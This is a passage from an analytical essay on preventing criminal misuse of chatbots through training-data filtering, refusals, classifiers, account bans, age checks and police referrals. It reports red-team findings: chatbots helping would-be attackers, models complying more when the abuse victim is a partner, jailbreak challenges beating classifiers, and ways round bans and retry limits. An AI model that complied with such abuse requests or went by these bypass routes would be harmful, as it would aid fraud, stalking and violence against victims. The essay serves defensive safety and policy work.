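The most direct attempt to use situational crime prevention against the misuse of language models concerns cheating at university. Birks and Clare (2023), in *Linking artificial intelligence facilitated academic misconduct to existing prevention frameworks*, apply its five groups of techniques before, during and after an assignment. Teachers could compare a student's supervised and unsupervised marks and ask for an oral defence if the gap is unusually large. Students could sign a declaration of honesty before submitting their work. Universities could also keep essays and recheck them when detection improves, as sports authorities do with athletes' drug-test samples.

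These are sensible ideas, but Birks and Clare present no data on whether any of them reduces cheating, and they call for research on this. They also describe situational prevention as effective across all crime types, which is a stronger claim than the evaluations of locks, warnings and age limits support. All their measures change the assignment or the university's procedures, because a university cannot change ChatGPT. An AI company can change the chatbot but has no influence over the exam.

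*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) compares trends in reports of malicious internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams for about a year before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Its theory is based on affordances, the uses that a tool's design makes possible, which are close to what criminologists mean by opportunity. Luu and Samuel looked for a jump at the release date or a change in the trend afterwards, and they present the results as evidence that generative AI is associated with cybercrime. This method cannot easily separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events around that time, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in the same month. The study also cannot show whether a safeguard works, because it did not compare products with different safeguards.

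*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) comes closest to the reasoning of rational choice theory. It models how a propagandist's costs change when a company trains its model to resist misuse or monitors its users, and concludes that these controls help mainly when there is no open rival model or when propagandists are reluctant to switch to one. This prediction rests on assumed costs, so, like Birks and Clare's proposals, it still needs to be tested on real behaviour.

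### Safety by design and testing before release

Safety by design means anticipating abuse and building in protections before release. People who recommend it for generative AI rarely mention crime scripts, but they often reason in the same way. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) recommends that developers use the foundation's lists of known images and web addresses to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of training data, which interrupts the preparation. It also recommends built-in protections, which make the act itself technically harder, and moderation, which detects CSAM once someone has made it.

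The charity argues that safeguards should have been in place from the start, citing the 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse it identified in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Video generators also became much more capable over that period, so the increase does not measure how many videos earlier safeguards would have prevented.

The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) points out that responsibility is hard to assign when different companies supply the computing power, develop the model and run the product. It also calls for closer cooperation between specialists in responsible AI and the trust-and-safety teams that handle abuse on existing platforms. A script could help divide the work, because a company can give each step to whoever controls the relevant feature.

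Developers test for abuse by having people attack a product before release, a practice called red teaming. With a script, an instruction to "test for fraud" becomes a series of tasks. Testers use the same tools as an ordinary customer to try to create a false identity, write to 50 strangers and keep several of them talking for a week. They record where the product stopped them and how long it took to find a way around. These records show more about how well the product resists abuse than the percentage of single prompts it refused, since a model can refuse to write a "romance scam" and still help with every part of one.

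Outsiders have run tests of this kind on products already on sale. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes an experiment in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as users who showed an interest in violence, using scenarios based on real attacks, including school shootings. After one discussion of long-range rifles, DeepSeek ended its reply with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The earlier messages made that answer alarming, so a tester who had asked only for a comparison of rifles would have learned much less.

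Short tests can also miss harm that builds up slowly. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) recommends testing longer conversations that escalate and developing responses other than refusing or closing the account. Both recommendations make sense for romance fraud, where the early messages are innocent and a banned scammer can buy another account.

The law has been an obstacle to testing whether models can produce CSAM, because a tester who succeeds in making an illegal image may commit a crime. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill included provisions to let designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test models. The charity replied that allowing tests is different from requiring them. Companies may have another reason to test, because the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* advised them to do so after the House of Lords backed criminal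 penalties for supplying certain chatbots.

Red teamers test only for the abuses they have thought of. Cornish adds that offenders' scripts develop mainly through dealing with obstacles, so each new safeguard gives offenders something to work around. A company that tests only before release will soon have an out-of-date script.

### When the abuser knows the victim

A partner, relative or former friend doesn't have to find a stranger and win her trust, as a scammer does, and may already know her passcode and daily routine. McGlynn and colleagues note that Florence, the Massachusetts stalker, had once been a friend of the woman his chatbots impersonated. He gave one chatbot the date of her mother's death and the name of her husband's employer. These details made the impersonation more convincing, but a filter for street addresses would have missed them.

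Some chatbots have also been more likely to help when the victim is the user's partner. For *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch sent 1,600 prompts to each of six systems in December 2025. The prompts asked for a message justifying abuse such as tracking a woman, threatening her or sharing her intimate images. Four systems refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them.

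The researchers then used 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the victim, for example as "my wife" or as "a stranger". Describing her as a partner made the two stricter systems 4.4 and 10.8 times as likely to comply. Because nothing else differed, the description almost certainly caused the increase. These multiples would not apply to ordinary use, because Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose many scenarios in which the systems had already complied. The starting rates were also low. Claude had complied with 3.4% of the original prompts, or 0.7% excluding answers that came with a warning. Both companies have since released newer models.

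This failure undermines the measures meant to remove excuses. A man who feels uneasy about tracking his girlfriend can ask a chatbot why it is an act of love, and a chatbot that complies has given him an excuse. Developers can check for the problem with little effort by running every abuse test twice and changing only the relationship. They can't rely on users to correct the model in conversation, because when Lyu and colleagues told the systems that an answer had been harmful, the systems acknowledged it, but 96–100% of the same prompts worked again in a new chat.

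Access to the victim's phone creates a different problem, because most account safeguards treat whoever is logged in as the account's owner. A partner with her passcode can read her saved conversations, ask the chatbot what it remembers about her or send requests in her name. An identity check confirms only that the account is hers, and an alert about a suspicious login may arrive on the phone he is holding.

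The victim's own requests can be difficult too. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) gives the example of a woman whose partner insists on seeing her location at all times. She asks an assistant to write the letter he expects, apologising for having refused. Writing the letter helps him control her, but refusing leaves her to face him without it. The best reply would probably help with the letter and ask whether she is safe. It could also mention a helpline, although that might put her in danger if he reads her messages.

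Existing tools often handle such situations badly. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models, two of them built for victims of partner violence. In that review, 60% of the answers about abuse through technology lacked critical safety warnings. The paper also cites a study which found that 16 of 36 chatbots designed to help with domestic violence had no privacy policy.

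A designer could require the passcode again before showing old conversations, keep sensitive words out of notifications and offer a chat that leaves no record. An abuser can get past the passcode by demanding it. A chat without a record would protect a woman looking for help, but her partner could use it too, and the police would then have less evidence of what he had asked.

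## What do refusals, filters and removed capabilities achieve?

A crime script shows where an abuse could be interrupted, but a developer still has to decide what the product should do at that point. Four measures act on the model or on a single request. All of them make an offence take more effort, but they draw on different techniques in Cornish and Clarke's list.

| Measure | Technique | Everyday counterpart |
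|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of training | Control tools | Toughened beer glasses that don't break into sharp pieces |
| Train the model to refuse | Control tools | A shop that won't sell spray paint to teenagers |
| Check requests and replies with a classifier | Control access and screen exits | Baggage checks and merchandise tags |
| Withhold a tool or feature | Control access | A storeroom that opens only with a staff card |

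People with enough skill and patience can circumvent any of these safeguards.

### Leaving material out of training

A model can't easily explain what it never learned, so a developer can remove documents on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and others without it. They used a keyword list to flag suspect documents, about 8% of the main collection, and removed them all. For the last stage of training, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half.

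On the harder of two sets of questions about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The gap in their knowledge also lasted through more than ten times as much further training as it did when developers suppressed the knowledge after a model had learned it. This durability matters for open-weight models because the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded.

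These were small models answering test questions about fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. They could still use the missing information when a document supplied it, so a search tool can undo some of the benefit.

Filtering training data seems to work much better for removing factual knowledge than for changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training did not consistently make other teams' models safer. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be abusive does not depend on precise knowledge. If so, filtering will do little to prevent harassment.

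Filtering may work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as models grew, but the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could put the removed material back fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find this expensive. A developer who filters too much can therefore correct the mistake later.

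### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro could still hack

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published a rare comparison of a very large model trained with and without material related to cyberattacks. Moonshot had filtered this material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the filtered version solved 81% of the tasks and an unfiltered version solved 90.5%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

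The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had scored 57 points higher than K3, and the removal eliminated about a sixth of that gain.

This is partly because Moonshot started the removal late. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of extra training, so the removal could not affect everything K3 had already learned. But that can't be the main reason, because K3 had learned the same things and solved only a third of the tasks.

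Most of the remaining ability probably came from material that Moonshot chose to keep. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Finding a weakness in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one. The test also supplied the program's source code and a short hint, which reduced the need for specialist knowledge. The filter may have missed some security material too, but Moonshot's figures can't show how much.

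CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, similarly argues that a system trained to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. O'Brien and colleagues removed facts that a small model could hardly have inferred on its own. Moonshot, by contrast, was trying to remove one use of a general skill that it was also selling, and a much larger reduction would probably have made K3.1 Pro worse at ordinary programming.

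Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing an open model with more hacking ability than those already available. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. The removal may have met that aim, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a capable tool for an attacker.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers train a model on examples and ratings of good and bad answers so that it refuses prohibited requests, even ones it could answer.

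The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has examined how much difference safeguards make to ordinary crime. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Twelve were ordinary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. The other two were open-weight models altered to remove their safeguards.

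Law enforcement and policy specialists helped design the scenarios. Each test conversation had twelve fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime from planning to finding more victims. Some conversations stated a criminal purpose and others concealed it. The researchers ran each of the 20,088 combinations of prompts and settings five times.

An AI grader then scored every answer on two six-point scales. The first measured whether the answer gave the user something to use in a crime, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for ready-to-use material. The second measured how much information the answer gave, with 2 for what a basic web search would provide and 4 for detailed guidance.

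| Answers | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| All models, scoring 1 or 2 | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| All models, scoring 4 or more | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| The two altered models, scoring 4 or more | 22.5% | 10.7% |

Only about one answer in fifteen came from the altered models, so the figures imply that the other twelve models gave ready-to-use material between 4% and 5% of the time, about a fifth as often as the altered ones. The choice of model affected this score more than did the type of fraud, the user's apparent expertise or whether the prompts admitted a criminal purpose.

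Mai and colleagues conclude that safeguards greatly reduce how much useful help a criminal gets. They did not test the same models with and without safeguards, so other differences between the models could explain part of the gap. But both models with their safeguards removed were fairly small, which should have made them less helpful, so the conclusion is more convincing. The evidence is weaker for information than for usable material, because an ordinary Mistral model scored higher on the information scale than either altered model when the prompts concealed their purpose.

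Refusals also depended on whether the prompt revealed a criminal purpose. When prompts hid it, models scored an average of 0.86 points higher for usable material, though most still stayed close to generic information. Refusals have this basic limit because a model has to infer a user's purpose from text the user chose to write.

The study probably understates what a determined criminal could get from the models, because the prompts were fixed and the researchers made little effort to defeat the safeguards. It also covered only text, although much AI-related fraud uses fake images and video. All fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier. The comparison with web search rested on expert judgement, because nobody did the same tasks with a search engine.

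### Checking requests and replies with classifiers

A classifier can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes thousands of sample conversations based on the list, and the classifiers learn from them.

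Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters, called classifiers, against 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get past Claude's safeguards. Claude blocked 14% of the prompts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. Refusals of harmless conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance in a sample of 5,000. In a later public challenge with 339 participants, nobody beat every level in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the seventh.

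A later version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, checks conversations in two stages:

1. A very cheap check of the model's internal activity runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them on.
2. A larger classifier reads the request and the reply together, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the reply.

The lightweight check can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anyone by itself. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness. They would have found about four at the older system's rate, so some of the improvement could be luck.

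Anthropic's new classifier system has a refusal rate about a third lower than the older system's, which was 0.073% of real queries in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the reduction at 87%, but that overstates the improvement because the original system's 0.38% rate came from a different and much smaller sample.

A low average error rate can also hide a high rate for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the first system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of expert-level ones. When abuse is very rare, most blocked requests may be harmless even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose 20 of every million queries seek help with a weapon and the classifier catches 19 of them. If it flags 0.05% of all queries, it blocks 500 per million, of which 481 are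 harmless.

Safeguards can make an attack less useful as well as harder, because bypassing them can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two bypasses on advanced science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

A company can also respond quickly to a bypass when it runs the model itself. In July 2026 Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with a new classifier that stopped over 99% of attempts using the technique that had prompted American export controls, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique and is little guide to how well the classifier would stop a new one.

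In both papers, these impressive results come from classifiers built to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer in that field is often dangerous no matter who receives it. Classifiers for romance scams are much less likely to be as accurate, because most of the messages look harmless.

### Withholding a tool or feature

Withholding a feature is useful when there is no reliable way to identify who will misuse it. For example, few people need a companion chatbot to research private individuals, so most users would lose little if developers removed that kind of search.

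A company can also withhold its most capable model for one subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to Opus 5 instead, a model with less biological ability. Users still received answers, but anyone planning harm had less capable help. Anthropic knew this would affect many harmless requests and accepted this so that it could release Fable 5 for other subjects sooner.

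Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules and retrained its classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. So the company came to judge most of the queries that the original filter diverted safe enough to allow. Its figures don't show whether either version of the filter prevented an attack.

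A restriction can cover only part of a subject. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code but keeps a wide safety margin around riskier cybersecurity work, and that margin still blocks some harmless requests.

Developers may eventually be able to withhold an ability more precisely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users.

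### What to say when refusing

A refusal can do more than withhold help. If a man asks how to read his girlfriend's private messages, the chatbot could just decline or also add something.

| Response | What it could add | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Nothing | He assumes it is a mistake and asks again |
| Warning | Reading her messages without permission may be a crime | He ignores it, or an innocent user feels accused |
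| Safe partial answer | How to raise his suspicions with her | The permitted part turns out to help him control her |
| Referral | A service for people worried about their own behaviour | He is not interested, or no suitable service exists |

The warning and the referral are meant to remove excuses, while the partial answer gives him a lawful way to deal with what is bothering him. The product can include all three without weakening the refusal.

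Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned these responses to people making prohibited requests in a chatbot and recorded what they did next. The nearest evidence comes from warnings on search engines and Pornhub, where researchers could see whether people searched again or clicked for help. Those results may not carry over, because people can argue with a chatbot but not with a notice above search results. A conversation might make them reconsider, or give them more chances to persuade the model to comply.

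A company could run such a trial by refusing every request, varying what comes after the refusal, and counting how many people try again, accept the safer help or follow a referral. It should not withhold a helpline from someone who may be in immediate danger just to create a comparison group.

Until there is a trial, the best default seems to be a refusal with a short explanation, a safe alternative and, where a suitable service exists, a referral. This takes little effort to provide and is more useful than a bare refusal to people who were refused by mistake. The explanation should include the rule but not the words that triggered the refusal.

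The altered models in the AI Security Institute's study often added ethical advice to harmful answers, but this did not make the answers safe. One reply about dating profiles told the user not to create a fake persona, and the grader still gave it a 4 for usable material.

### Refusal rates and abuse prevented

Companies and researchers often report the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses. To estimate how much abuse a safeguard prevents, they would need to know what people do afterwards:

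abuse prevented = people who attempt it × (share who cause harm without the safeguard − share who cause harm with it)

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a scam and it refuses 950 of them. Without the refusals, 100 of the 1,000 would have defrauded someone, and 90 still do, because they write the messages themselves or use another product. The chatbot refused 95% of the requests but prevented only 10% of the frauds. A chatbot that refused less often could prevent more fraud if it withheld something people couldn't easily get elsewhere.

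Refusals also vary in value. Two thirds of the answers in the AI Security Institute's study were refusals or provided no more than a basic web search would. Refusing to repeat what a search engine shows would raise a model's score but probably prevent very little crime. One detailed answer may help a criminal more than a hundred vague ones, even if it takes ten attempts to get.

A refusal rate can make a less accurate model look safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 stand-ins for biological sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 told the two apart better than Claude Sonnet 5. It refused 71 of the toxins and 18 of the harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Yet Sonnet 5 had the higher overall refusal rate, at 47% compared with 44.5%. Because the task was to check sequences for danger, a refusal was also more likely to hinder a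 safety check than to prevent an attack.

For some serious crimes, even refusal rates are unavailable. CTC Sentinel found no apparent plans for systematic tests of how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Such tests would be worth running because a model that readily helps is clearly faulty.

Evidence about real crimes is also hard to connect to particular safeguards. Mai and colleagues note that reports of AI-related incidents rarely identify the model or describe how its safeguards performed. Police and fraud investigators could start by recording which product an offender used, which requests it refused and what the offender did next.

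## What do identity checks, monitoring and account bans add?

A refusal deals with one request, but the same person can immediately rephrase it, start a new chat or open another account. Account-level measures can take this history into account. They can also catch abuse in which each message looks harmless by itself, such as a romance scammer's small talk with forty strangers.

### From sign-up to a police report

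Anonymity and the ability to retry without penalty are both opportunities in the criminological sense, because a user who expects nobody to trace him runs little risk, and a refused user loses nothing by trying again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a refusal, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company suspends an account after five refused attempts, one account gives him about a 5% chance, and he needs 20 accounts to make all 100 attempts. Real users learn from each failure, so their odds are better than this, but they still need new accounts to keep trying. Getting 20 accounts is much harder when each requires an identity document rather than just an email address.

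| Step | What it changes for an offender | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up with a phone number or payment card | Each account takes more effort and leaves a trace | Buying or stealing an account |
| Age or identity check | He is less anonymous, or loses access to adult features | A false birth date or someone else's document |
| Usage limits | Retrying prompts or writing to many victims takes longer | Spreading the work over several accounts |
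| Detection of patterns across conversations | The company is more likely to notice him | Dividing the task between rival chatbots |
| Human review | An innocent-looking pattern may no longer protect him | A believable cover story |
| Suspension | He loses the account and its history | Opening another account |
| Report to a child-protection body or the police | He may face arrest | False details and a hidden location |

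OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how monitoring and bans work in ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context, along with any relevant earlier behaviour, and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

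As with Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, the first check can be oversensitive because its result isn't final. But human review is slow, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can use it for only a small share of conversations.

### What the misuse reports disclose

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software probably made most of the decisions. Users appealed 398,000 times, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

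Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans, but neither figure is the share of bans that were mistaken. That share could be higher than 0.4%, because some innocent users won't have appealed. It is probably lower than 11%, because someone who runs dozens of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. A company could estimate the share of mistaken bans by having outside reviewers check a random sample.

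The 11.4 million bans don't measure crime either, because Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported country, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. When Anthropic studied accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, it chose 832 with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives no total for banned accounts. The company's threat reports instead count networks, each of which might be a handful of people or a large scam compound. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

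In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that passes reports of CSAM to the police, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI may have more users who upload pictures, and, as OpenAI has explained, several reports can concern the same user or image, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT users commit eight times as much abuse. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Those reports concern material that already existed, so they provide little evidence of whether people are using Claude to produce more.

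The case studies are more informative about how abuse works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network the company banned for posing as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, using both hand-written prompts and an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian scam operation that began with a tip from WhatsApp. Such tips can help because a chatbot company sees only fragments of the abuse, while a messaging service is closer to the victims. But companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its own as notable and novel rather than typical.

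None of these figures measures how much abuse takes place, because a company can count only what it detects. A rise in bans may mean more abuse, better detection or stricter rules. The reports also don't include the share of banned users who return. OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after a ban, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. A company could estimate the share by counting how many banned users reappear within a month with the same device, phone number or payment card. This would miss the most careful offenders, so the true share would be higher.

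Prevented harm is the hardest thing to measure. A banned scammer who opens a new account the same afternoon may lose only a few hours, or he may be set back much further if he also loses months of saved conversations with victims. The companies could learn something by asking messaging services or banks whether the network's known accounts became inactive after a ban.

### Companion services in Australia

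On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required four providers of AI companions (chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners) to explain how they had protected children between July and September. Their answers appear in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* and include details that companies seldom volunteer. eSafety did not test the answers, so they show only what the companies admitted to, not how well their safeguards worked.

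All four relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age, and eSafety concluded that none had robust age assurance.

| Service | Response to an under-age user | Trust and safety staff | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Permanent ban or suspension | 37 | Age checks in Australia, and no open-ended chat there for under-18s |
| Chai | None | 6.5 | No free chat in Australia from March 2026 |
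| Chub AI | Permanent ban or suspension | 0 | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | Permanent ban or suspension | 0 (of 7 employees) | Age assurance and better CSAM detection, made or planned |

A child who gave a false birth date to open an account can give another after a permanent ban. The ban keeps her out only if the company can detect that she is a child and recognise her when she returns.

The penalties for seeking abuse material were also weak. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate it, which eSafety considered inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when its software found new abuse material in the chatbot's replies, but not when it found a request for such material in a user's prompt. Its users could therefore keep trying without risking their accounts until an attempt succeeded. Character.AI could penalise these failed attempts without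 new technology, because it already detected the prompts.

Chai tried a different response. When its classifiers flagged a prompt about self-harm or child abuse material, it passed the conversation to a separate model trained to refuse the request. Chai said this model condemned requests for abuse material and offered resources to people who mentioned self-harm. However, eSafety found that Chai had not directed these users to help during the reporting period, and listed real-time redirection among the improvements Chai made or planned afterwards. The approach is promising because a model built for this purpose can respond more consistently than a companion that is also playing a character. But Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Chub AI had no data on error rates, and Nomi had stopped recording some of its error rates.

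Character.AI's later change is easier to judge because it removed the risky feature, open-ended chat, for Australian under-18s instead of trying to filter every conversation. TikTok did much the same for its youngest users. Character.AI's change still depends on the new age checks, because a teenager who passes as an adult keeps the feature.

Chub AI blocked Australian users from 1 October 2025, after eSafety had begun to engage with it but two weeks before the formal notices. Before the block, Australians who searched for certain companions saw a message that some content was restricted in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN." Anyone who used a VPN to hide their location then could probably get round the later block too. The block will have kept out casual users, including many children, but a company that has left a country has less reason to answer questions from the regulator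 there.

### Age prediction and parental controls

Many more young people use general chatbots than companion services. In eSafety's 2026 survey, 79% of Australians aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion.

OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system uses signals linked to an account to estimate whether its owner is under 18, and gives likely teenagers a more restricted version. The estimate can change as the signals change. Adults can leave the restricted version by verifying their age, which may require an identity document or a selfie video (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

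ChatGPT's age-detection system has misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-18 users a week, so that rate would leave about 12 million of them with adult settings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version but doesn't give a rate. A stricter threshold reduces one error and increases the other, so the 12% means little without the share of adults misclassified as minors.

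Age prediction is harder to fool than a typed birth date, because a teenager would have to imitate an adult's habits for weeks. Erring towards treating users as teenagers is also less dangerous in ChatGPT than on a social network, because an adult placed in ChatGPT's teenage version gets a more restricted chatbot and no access to real children.

A user's age is relevant to preventing misuse as well as to protecting children from harmful material. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would give teenagers less practical information about weapons even when they showed no sign of violent intent, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). This lets the company be strict with teenagers, who seldom need the information, without withholding it from every adult hunter or novelist.

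In routine activity theory's terms, parental controls add a capable guardian. A parent can link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings, but can't read the conversations. In rare cases, OpenAI may alert the parent after software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI describes these alerts as protection for a teenager in trouble, and doesn't promise one when the teenager seems to be planning to hurt someone else. The controls also have no effect if the parent never links an account, or if the teenager uses a second, unlinked account. There appear to be no published outside tests of whether the controls prevent misuse.

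### Verified access for professionals

Account checks can also let a company relax a safeguard for people who need sensitive help. Toxicologists and security testers ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. Anthropic's first classifiers wrongly flagged about a quarter of expert-level chemistry questions. A company could check these users' identity and employer once, then unlock only the subject that the job requires. It could also keep a record of use so that it could trace misuse to a named person.

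Professional standing is an imperfect guide to intentions. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the targeted companies. That person might have passed a check of professional history.

Criminals can also steal access from legitimate users who could pass any identity check. The same report describes attackers who stole a company's API key, a password that lets software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. Verified access therefore needs continued monitoring for sudden changes in use, and permissions that expire. Tying the most sensitive permissions to a particular device or workplace network would also be safer, because a stolen password alone would not be enough to use them.

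### When to tell the police

A company can respond to most abuse on its own by closing the account. That may not be enough when a user seems likely to attack someone, because the attack may not depend on the chatbot.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. Staff considered telling the police but decided against it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). In February 2026, according to Canadian police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

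OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to Seek Your Sounds, the company argued that referring too many people also does harm, for example because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. Only months earlier, in 2025, users had reacted angrily when they learned that reviewers could pass threats to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*).

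A simple calculation shows what such a threshold involves. Let *p* be the chance that the user will attack, *B* the harm that a referral would avert in that case, and *C* the harm of sending police to someone who was never going to attack. A referral does more good than harm on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

If *B* is 50 times *C*, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 2% chance of attacking. *B* could be far larger for a mass shooting, which would lower the threshold further. This is a strong argument against waiting until a user names a target and a date. But *B* is only the harm that the police would actually prevent, which is small if they can't identify the user or have no power to act. Many weak tips would reduce it further, because officers would have less time for each.

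Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Mental health and behavioural experts also helped to assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

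O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company had probably begun to loosen them before the attack. In her letter, she doesn't mention any attempt to apply the loosened criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Rechecking recent bans for violence whenever the criteria change would be an easy precaution, since reviewers have already found those users.

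The case also exposes a weakness of bans. A ban without a referral may be reasonable for a scammer who needs the tool to run the scam. But someone who seems to be planning violence can still fire a gun without ChatGPT, and the ban stops the company from seeing later messages that could have served as a warning.

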